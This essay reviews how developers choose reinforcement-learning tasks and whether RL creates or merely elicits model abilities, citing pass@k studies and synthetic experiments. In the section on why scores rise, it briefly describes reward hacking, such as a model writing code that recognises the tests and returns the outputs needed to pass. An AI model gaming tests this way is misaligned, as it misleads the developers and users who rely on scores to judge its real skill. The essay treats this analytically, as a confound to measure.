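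A reinforcement-learning task may cost less to buy than to train on. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the cost of training on one task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They concluded that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, since saving money on the task would waste expensive computing.

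The authors run Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, and the 500,000 tokens were a projection one year ahead. With the 100,000 tokens they were seeing at the time, the same calculation gives 480 dollars for all five runs. An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the computing cost of a hard software task at 10 to 1,000 dollars, although a commenter thought this was at least ten times too low. None of the prices in the table clearly supports the forecast of a few thousand dollars for an ordinary task, but the argument that a developer should not use cheap tasks in expensive training is more convincing than the numbers.

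Total spending is harder to estimate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investment firm with money in the field, estimates Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, before an expected rise. Newer totals tend to combine environments with other data. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments.

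Even a billion dollars would be small compared with the cost of computing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. So if the range of tasks is too narrow, lack of money is probably not the main reason. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they could find experts but had trouble supervising them, checking their work and making sure the experts were not having a language model do it.

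### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so developers have made occasional success a condition for buying tasks. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true rate of 2 per cent, 64 attempts include at least one success about 73 per cent of the time, and 128 attempts about 92 per cent. A success rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so one founder would want a person to solve it without seeing the answer first.

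At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Such a task still produces updates. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of the update depends on the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.46 at a success rate of 70 per cent and 0.14 at 2 per cent, so the easier task moves the model more than three times as much as the harder one. Presumably developers drop it because they would rather use the computing on something the model cannot yet do.

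Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of training its Qwen 3 model, but Patel and Kourabi note that these were heavily selected. The team excluded problems it had used in an earlier stage and chose ones that covered many subjects and were as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Testing whether a problem is within reach requires the model to attempt it repeatedly, which uses a lot of computation before training begins.

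This way of choosing tasks favours areas where the model is already partly competent, because it can make progress there and each success brings slightly harder tasks within reach. One researcher wanted a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and another said that tasks should resemble each other and draw on the same skills. Both are sensible ways to help a model learn, but they also give developers a reason to add tasks where they already have many, whether or not a benchmark covers the area.

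### What can be graded, what sells and what is cheap

Mathematics and programming came first because a program can check the answers. *MiMo* (2025) reports that Xiaomi's team trained an early model on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems, all chosen because they could be checked automatically. The researcher Jason Wei proposed "Verifier's Law", the idea that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Sean Cai used it to explain the order in which AI products mature.

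Developers can now relax this limit by having a language model grade against a rubric, a list of conditions that experts write. Huxiu gives the example of a boss who says only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to search messages and calendars to find out whom and when, and then book the trip. A program can verify that the model sent an email, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked the attachment. Some rubrics for such tasks run to more than a hundred conditions. The grader rewards only what the experts thought to write down. Their time is also expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise the $400 rate.

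Developers are now moving towards office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides, because of its commercial value. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for what is "valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected these workflows to "explode" during 2026. Huxiu reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were working through finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value. The companies still choose different tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as centred on code, with other fields growing, while OpenAI had bought hundreds of mock websites for an agent that uses a browser. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drove the buying. These differences are good support for premise 2, since the companies face the same enormous range of possible tasks.

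Some of the cheapest tasks to make may be among the least useful. Mathematics problems are cheap because they need only a question and an answer, with no simulated software. But one founder told Barber and Denain that they transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking. These are impressions from people in the trade, and the interviews include no experimental evidence for them.

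Bugs are also easy to make. SWE-smith plants errors in working code, using either a language model or simple rules such as swapping the two branches of a condition, and keeps any change that breaks a test. This gives a developer many more tasks per project than waiting for real repairs. But a swapped condition may be nothing like the bugs programmers usually fix, so Kourabi and Patel expect developers to combine planted bugs with real ones.

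Suppliers cut costs too, and the buyer may not know. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a second article on the Chinese trade, describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan for each, but after several rounds of subcontracting, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Developers typically inspected 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so suppliers took care over the first 5 per cent and used scripts to fill in the rest. This material was more for imitation than for RL, but suppliers could do the same with RL tasks. Cai likewise alleges that American suppliers routinely sell invented exercises as records of real work.

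### Whether benchmarks steer the choice

Sutskever described premise 3 by saying that people "take inspiration from the evals", meaning the benchmarks. Some of this influence is publicly visible. Prime Intellect, a company with a public collection of environments, offers bounties for new ones, and Barber and Denain found that its list included versions of prominent benchmarks, along with textbook questions and AI research problems. Patel and Kourabi wrote in 2025 that most public environments were single-turn problems tied to an evaluation, but they gave no count, and the private environments that large developers buy may be different.

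Benchmarks and training tasks also come from the same people. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best task writers are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Bespoke Labs builds environments that are used for both training and testing (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Someone who has spent years writing tests will probably bring the same habits to training tasks, such as preferring short questions with one clear answer. That could make training tasks resemble benchmarks even if no one copied any test questions.

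According to Huxiu's second article, some Chinese data companies steer developers' choice of tasks by publishing a benchmark that nearly every model fails, waiting for developers to worry, and then selling them matching training data. To keep scores low, the companies may write graders that reject valid solutions, leave the question ambiguous or chain unrelated tasks together. Part of this account comes from the blog of Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on this stage of training, and much of the rest comes from unnamed insiders. If the account is accurate, some benchmarks exist mainly to create demand for training tasks.

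Developers' own statements give only vague hints about how they choose RL tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is subtitled *Building a Hill-Climbing Machine*. Hill climbing means making many small changes and keeping those that raise a score, which is close to what Sutskever described. But Microsoft's team applies the phrase to its whole process, including pretraining, and we can't tell from it which scores the team used to decide which RL tasks to build. Patel and Kourabi express the general attitude more bluntly, writing that "if it can be measured, it can be improved via RL" in a discussion of a health benchmark for which more than 260 physicians wrote rubrics.

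Nearly all the evidence that developers choose RL tasks to raise benchmark scores is testimony, some of it anonymous and much of it from people who sell tasks or write about those who do. The best-documented fact is that SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified use the same kind of project and the same rule about which tests must pass. This similarity could have arisen without anyone targeting the benchmark, because anyone who needs to grade code automatically, whether for a test or for training, will end up using old pull requests and their tests. The evidence for pretraining is much better, since the Olmo team published a method that chooses the data mixture by benchmark results. The equivalent for RL would be a count of the tasks that a developer ordered after a poor benchmark result, but no developer seems to have published one.

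These explanations predict different failures. If developers imitate particular benchmarks, their models should do noticeably worse on a new test of the same kind. If developers merely prefer tasks that a program can check, their models should do well on the new test too, but disappoint on work that is hard to check. Scores could overstate usefulness in either case, so Sutskever's conclusion does not depend on premise 3 in its original form. It would be enough for grading, cost, benchmarks or something else to keep the training tasks unlike the work that users bring.

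### Tasks closer to real work

Training toward a benchmark is harmless, or even a good idea, if the benchmark is a fair sample of useful work. OpenAI tried to build such a benchmark with GDPval. It chose the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, picked 44 occupations within them, and had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write over a thousand tasks. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's rather than checking it against a single correct answer. A developer who trained a model to prepare tax returns and client presentations because of GDPval would also be serving customers.

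GDPval's tasks are still tidier than real work. Each comes with a prompt and the necessary documents, and Kourabi and Patel think the benchmark leans towards unusually specific digital work. Training environments have started to include some of the complications of a real job. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving beyond SWE-bench-style tests towards a programmer's whole working setup, with a code editor and a system for tracking assignments. Kourabi and Patel describe combining these with a simulated Slack, so that someone can interrupt the model halfway through a task to ask for a change.

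Developers can also base tasks on what users do instead of on a benchmark. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, can turn its users' activity into training tasks, and Kourabi and Patel credit such data with letting it train competitive models on far less money than the largest developers have. In January 2026, they thought that Google, which can see how people use its documents and spreadsheets, had not yet used this advantage, partly for political reasons. Huxiu reports that the founder of a profitable AI application in China asked an acquaintance at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the acquaintance said to give up the product and sell the data.

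User records correct some of the bias that benchmarks may introduce, but they have their own bias because people tend to ask an assistant for things it can already more or less do. The records are also incomplete. Huxiu points out that a company's files may show that an employee chose one supplier over another but not why, so the data company has to hire someone who has done the job to explain the choice.

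## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in fifty attempts, and after RL it solves the problem nine times in ten. RL has made the model reliable at something it could already do, although a user would probably call this a new ability. If RL never does more than this, pretraining sets the limits of what a model can do, and developers' choice of RL tasks determines which of its abilities become reliable. A model trained on contest problems would then become reliable at contests and remain erratic elsewhere, much as Sutskever described. If RL can also build abilities that pretraining left out, well-chosen tasks could extend what a model can do.

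### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually approach the question through pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is what counts for someone who asks once and uses the answer. With $k$ in the hundreds, pass@k comes closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

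RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. For example, a base model might solve 80 of 100 problems with probability 0.02 per attempt and never solve the other 20. After RL, it might solve 60 with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solve the other 40. Pass@1 would rise from 1.6% to 54%, while pass@256 would fall from about 80% to about 60%.

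| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 11.9% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 79.5% | 60.0% |

After RL, the model solves more than thirty times as many problems on a single attempt. But with 69 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more, because it can solve 80 problems and the trained model can solve only 60.

Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number, $n$, count the $c$ successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts would include a success:

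$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

New abilities are hard to define. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for cases where the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to show, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, and no experiment can tell a very small probability from zero. If the base model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. In practice, a "new" ability is one that the base model doesn't show within some feasible number of attempts, so the number chosen can change whether an ability counts as new.

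### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, giving the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models without RL caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

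In one experiment, the team followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| RL steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

For the first 150 steps, the model improved about equally on practised and new problems. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16.4 points on the practised problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, and its pass@256 on the new ones fell by 4.4. This pattern resembles Sutskever's example of the first student, who keeps working through the same collection of problems.

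RL makes successful attempts more likely, and since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, other approaches become rarer. Some of those would have solved problems on which the favoured approach fails. Yue and colleagues tested whether this loss of variety fully explains why the trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's. They raised the trained model's temperature, which makes its output more random, until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower, so the loss of variety is only part of the explanation.

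Results on individual problems are also consistent with RL bringing out existing abilities. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Out of about fifty programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including only one it hadn't solved before. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Unlike the RL-trained model, a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the stronger model's solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

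Other researchers have found similar results in smaller experiments. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

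### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once, and a model that guesses sensibly would do better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore objects that pass@k counts a base model's lucky guesses as successes. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

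There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the team had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with an RL-trained version of it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was held too late for its problems to be in the base model's pretraining text.

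This is a good reason to distrust large-$k$ results on contests with short numerical answers, but it applies less to the rest of Yue's evidence. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems that their models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The stricter measure also did not show a gain on every benchmark. Wen and colleagues found little difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. They attributed the Minerva result to the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and answers in freer forms.

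Wen and colleagues also explained why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. The average reward is then $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantage of an attempt in GRPO is

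$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where the positive value is for correct reasoning and the negative value for flawed reasoning. With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these come to about +1.00 and −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning although the grader never looks at it. The argument holds only while sound reasoning has the better chance of success, and it assumes a large group of attempts. It is also compatible with Yue's view, because it describes making sound solutions more frequent once the model produces some.

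A falling average can hide gains as well. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some which the base model failed 256 times in a row became solvable during RL, while others became unsolvable. Over time the losses increasingly offset the gains. The choice of training problems made a large difference. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems it already solved more often could lower it. Eight attempts are few, so the model could probably solve many of these "failed" problems occasionally.

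### Practice just beyond the pretraining range

Few developers disclose their pretraining text in detail, so researchers usually cannot tell whether a solution that appears after RL was already in that text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating their own text and training models on it from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and was pretrained only on arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, totaling 10 billion tokens.

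A program makes each problem by generating a network of quantities that depend on one another, then describing it as a story about, for example, zoos or schools. Suppose a zoo has 4 lions, twice as many elephants as lions, and 3 fewer zebras than elephants. Finding the total number of animals takes four operations: a multiplication to get 8 elephants, a subtraction to get 5 zebras, and two additions to get 17. The number of operations measures difficulty. The program can check every step of a solution against the network, and in their tests Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if all the steps and the answer were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

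Pretraining covered problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts per problem, the base model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some requiring 11 to 14 operations, and almost none requiring 15 to 20. The team then ran RL separately on problems of 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations, using 200,000 samples for each range.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model had practised. This resembles Yue's result, but the base model's pass@128 was already close to 100 per cent, so there was hardly any room for improvement. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128, both on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which had appeared in neither pretraining nor that RL run. The largest gain was 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not bring such gains.

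On the longest problems, every attempt fails in nearly every group, so GRPO produces no update. At 11 to 14 operations, the model occasionally succeeds, and it can then extend the methods that work there to longer problems. Developers who buy tasks with a success rate of 2 or 3 per cent are therefore choosing the kind of practice that added the most ability in this experiment. Training on tasks that the model already solves half the time may improve pass@1 more quickly but add less ability.

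Another experiment varied the story setting instead of the problem length. Pretraining covered one setting with problems of 2 to 20 operations, but the other with only two-operation problems, in varying amounts. RL then gave the model equal practice in both settings, at up to 20 operations. RL failed in the less familiar setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent, RL could build on the two-operation problems to solve even 20-operation ones, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128.

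The 1 per cent figure is not a rule for real corpora. One per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 60 billion tokens, more than all the LaTeX papers in the mix. Few subjects get that much, yet RL works on many subjects. A large model can also learn what a school or a zoo is from other text, whereas Zhang's models were trained only on word problems. Even so, RL on large models probably needs some foundation, and extra practice probably cannot always make up for a subject that pretraining left out.

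Mid-training can give a model a foundation for RL. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between RL and mid-training on worked solutions, both using problems of 11 to 14 operations. On problems of that length, mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a modest amount of mid-training followed by mostly RL worked better, and combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The model's own attempts during RL seemed more useful than worked solutions for learning to solve problems longer than any it had seen.

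### New combinations of old skills

A model trained on solutions of at most 14 operations has to keep a longer chain going to produce one of 18, but it needs no new kind of arithmetic. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught a model individual functions that transform strings of characters, then used RL to teach it to apply one function to the result of another. If $g$ doubles the last letter of a word and $f$ reverses the word, $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ttac". Someone who knows $f$ and $g$ perfectly may still get this wrong by applying them in the wrong order or losing track of the intermediate result.

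Yuan and colleagues found that RL taught new combinations of skills. They consider this a new skill because people also acquire skills by combining simpler ones. The data they released on Hugging Face include RL problems with one and two functions and a test with eight nested functions.

*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict this. After RL on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. Much of the difference comes from the training, since *OMEGA* deliberately left out every problem that required both skills, while Yuan's RL data included some combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, whereas practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.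 This suggests training a model that works with software on tasks such as finding a free hour in a calendar and then writing the invitation, rather than on searching and writing separately.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides stronger evidence that RL can do more than amplify existing abilities. The researchers used an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew all the pretraining data and could check every step. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts helped at first, but then progress stopped. If RL only made existing solutions more frequent, imitation should have worked nearly as well.

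Some of what looks like a new ability may still come from choosing better among existing ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that base models already sometimes revisit and check their work. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that knew more than one style of reasoning on different mixtures of two types of problem. Accuracy became nearly perfect, and the share of attempts in one style closely matched the share of problems that suited it. The mixture of tasks therefore determined how often the models used each style, but they still picked the right one for each problem. This makes the single-mindedness Sutskever suspected less of a concern, at least when every type of problem appears in training.

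Some researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of text. Most of the features involved in reasoning were already active before RL and grew stronger, but 13 had no measurable role in the first stages of training and a clear one by the end. This suggests that RL may create some abilities, although those 13 features could have already existed in the base model for some other purpose.

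### What the model learned before RL

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early RL can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to them. In the runs that worked, RL on the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on school arithmetic from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Some repeated runs on copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve.

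When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a pretrained copy of the model, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on a worked solution to each problem and then ran RL on the same problems, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning causes the loss of variety. The model has already seen the solutions when RL begins, so it has little left to discover during RL.

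I find this plausible only in part.

A rise at only 32 attempts does not rule out a loss at 256. In the 100-problem example, pass@32 rises from 38 to 60 per cent even though the model can no longer solve 20 of the problems. Yue's mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL, and their base models still overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The two results would be consistent if the pretraining text of Yue's models already contained many worked solutions, but that text is not public.

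Bansal and colleagues have firmer evidence that pretraining text affects what RL can achieve. On harder competition problems, RL on its own brought smaller gains. Making the model four times as large improved its scores before RL but hardly increased the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining increased that gain substantially. Developers who adjust their pretraining mix therefore also affect, perhaps without meaning to, where RL will later work well.

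Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to help with problems that a model cannot solve at all. They first had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those near the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 10 problems that it rarely solved and 10 that it narrowly failed to solve, and ran RL on a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

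The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions failed to solve 538 test problems. After training with the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others. Since the teacher's solutions add outside knowledge, as distillation does, the gain does not show what models can discover through RL alone. Results also varied widely between models. With ordinary RL, one model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, higher than with the curriculum, while another's fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on an easier benchmark.

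### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do with a given task. Qu measures this in two ways. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when someone tells it which step to do, and Qu scores it by the weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. Together they give three regimes:

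- In the amplification regime, the model knows the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. RL should make these more frequent, raising pass@1 much more than pass@k at large $k$.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model knows the steps but almost never puts them together. It may need examples of combinations, partial hints or rewards for intermediate steps before RL can help.
- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks some of the steps, and more pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning should come first.

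To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu taught three small models different parts of the task, gave them all the same RL, and tested them on 150 new problems with 64 attempts each. The table shows percentage results for Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and one for Gemma 3 (1 billion).

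| Model | Taught before RL | F alone / G alone | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | F | 100 / 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 | F, then 300 combinations | 97 / 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| Qwen3 | F and G | 100 / 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 | F and G | 100 / 100 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3 | F and G, then 100 combinations | 100 / 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
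| Qwen3 | F and G, then 300 combinations | 100 / 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

Qwen3 could perform F and G perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because it never produced a complete solution for the grader to reward. A third model, Qwen2.5, failed in the same way. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to change this. A model that can perform each skill separately therefore may not learn to combine them through RL, which limits how far Yuan's success generalises.

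Gemma appears to be an exception, since it also scored zero before RL but reached 47.6 per cent afterwards. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL a few correct answers to reinforce. A pass@64 of zero on a test can therefore miss an ability that the model shows just often enough for RL to strengthen.

The models that were taught only F and then 300 combinations are harder to reconcile with the theory. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, which should have put them in the acquisition-limited regime. But they used G correctly inside some longer solutions, and RL improved them. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support does not. GRPO's arithmetic already suggests the simpler lesson that some attempts have to succeed before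 RL can help. Finer rewards can loosen this condition. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments showed that models could learn problems with an initial pass@k of zero when the grader gave credit for partial progress.

### From small models to the largest ones

Small synthetic experiments are the best way to show that something can happen. Zhang's team knew every problem in its models' training data and checked every step of their solutions, so it could rule out memorization and luck when a model solved problems longer than any it had trained on. One such case is enough to refute the claim that RL can only repeat what pretraining contained. The failures in Qu's experiments likewise show that a model that has learned every part of a task can still gain nothing from RL.

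Such experiments are much weaker evidence of how often either happens in a frontier model. An arithmetic puzzle has a few known steps and one correct answer, whereas a programming job can be broken down in many ways, and nobody can list all the skills it needs. A model trained on trillions of tokens will already have seen many combinations of skills that are new to a small model, which should make amplification more common. It will also occasionally solve much harder problems, which gives RL more opportunities to extend its range. Qu's models received only 150 RL updates, and longer training can matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, one model seemed to have stopped improving, but 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

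The evidence closest to frontier scale comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. In a single run, the model's pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The developers interpret the early stage as RL bringing out abilities dormant since pretraining, and the later stage as RL making those abilities reliable. They tracked pass@1024 only during early training, so it might have fallen later, as pass@256 did in Yue's experiment. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because their developers do not release the base models.

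## Why a higher score need not mean a broader skill

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, but gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to about 71 per cent. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so someone who saw only the final scores might not guess that one of the two models had been trained on random rewards.

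The experiments with longer arithmetic problems and new combinations of skills show that RL can teach a model something new. A higher benchmark score is much weaker evidence of new learning, because scores can rise for several other reasons.

### Five reasons a score can rise

Suppose RL raises a model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark. The model may have become better at finding bugs in any kind of project. It may instead have improved only in the training setting, where the bug report is clear and the project comes with good tests. It may have become familiar with the benchmark's format, and so lose fewer points for putting a correct answer in the wrong place. If the original fixes were in its pretraining text, it may be recalling them. Or it may be reward hacking, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the outputs needed to pass.

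A developer can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time and comparing the model before and after RL. The table shows an example with invented scores.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Likely source of the lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 40 | 70 | 30 | |
| Same attempts, stricter grader | 38 | 64 | 26 | Reward hacking: 4 |
| New problems of the same kind | 36 | 54 | 18 | Memorised answers: 8 |
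| New problems, with examples of the format | 42 | 54 | 12 | Familiarity with the format: 6 |
| The same, in a different setting | 25 | 29 | 4 | Skill tied to the training setting: 8 |

Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The last 4 points remain after every change, so they are the best evidence of a general skill. The gains matter more than the scores because a new setting may be harder for both versions of the model. The split is approximate because the causes overlap, and testing them in another order would give somewhat different figures. Outsiders can usually test a commercial model this way only after RL, so they can measure its scores but not its gains.

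### How much a grade tells the model

A pass-or-fail grade carries little information, especially when the result is predictable. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of a pass-or-fail attempt gives the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the average is about 0.14 bits. A pass would then give 5.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but 49 attempts in 50 fail, and each failure gives only 0.03 bits. In pretraining, every token gives $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The word "Celsius", at a probability of 0.2, gives 2.3 bits on its own.

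The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information during most of pretraining. In RL, a 10,000-token attempt graded pass or fail supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token attempt at most 0.000001. The essay proposes that this lower rate limits the breadth of models' skills but not their depth. Pretraining on text about everything improved thousands of skills nobody had targeted, whereas RL improves the ones developers chose to train.

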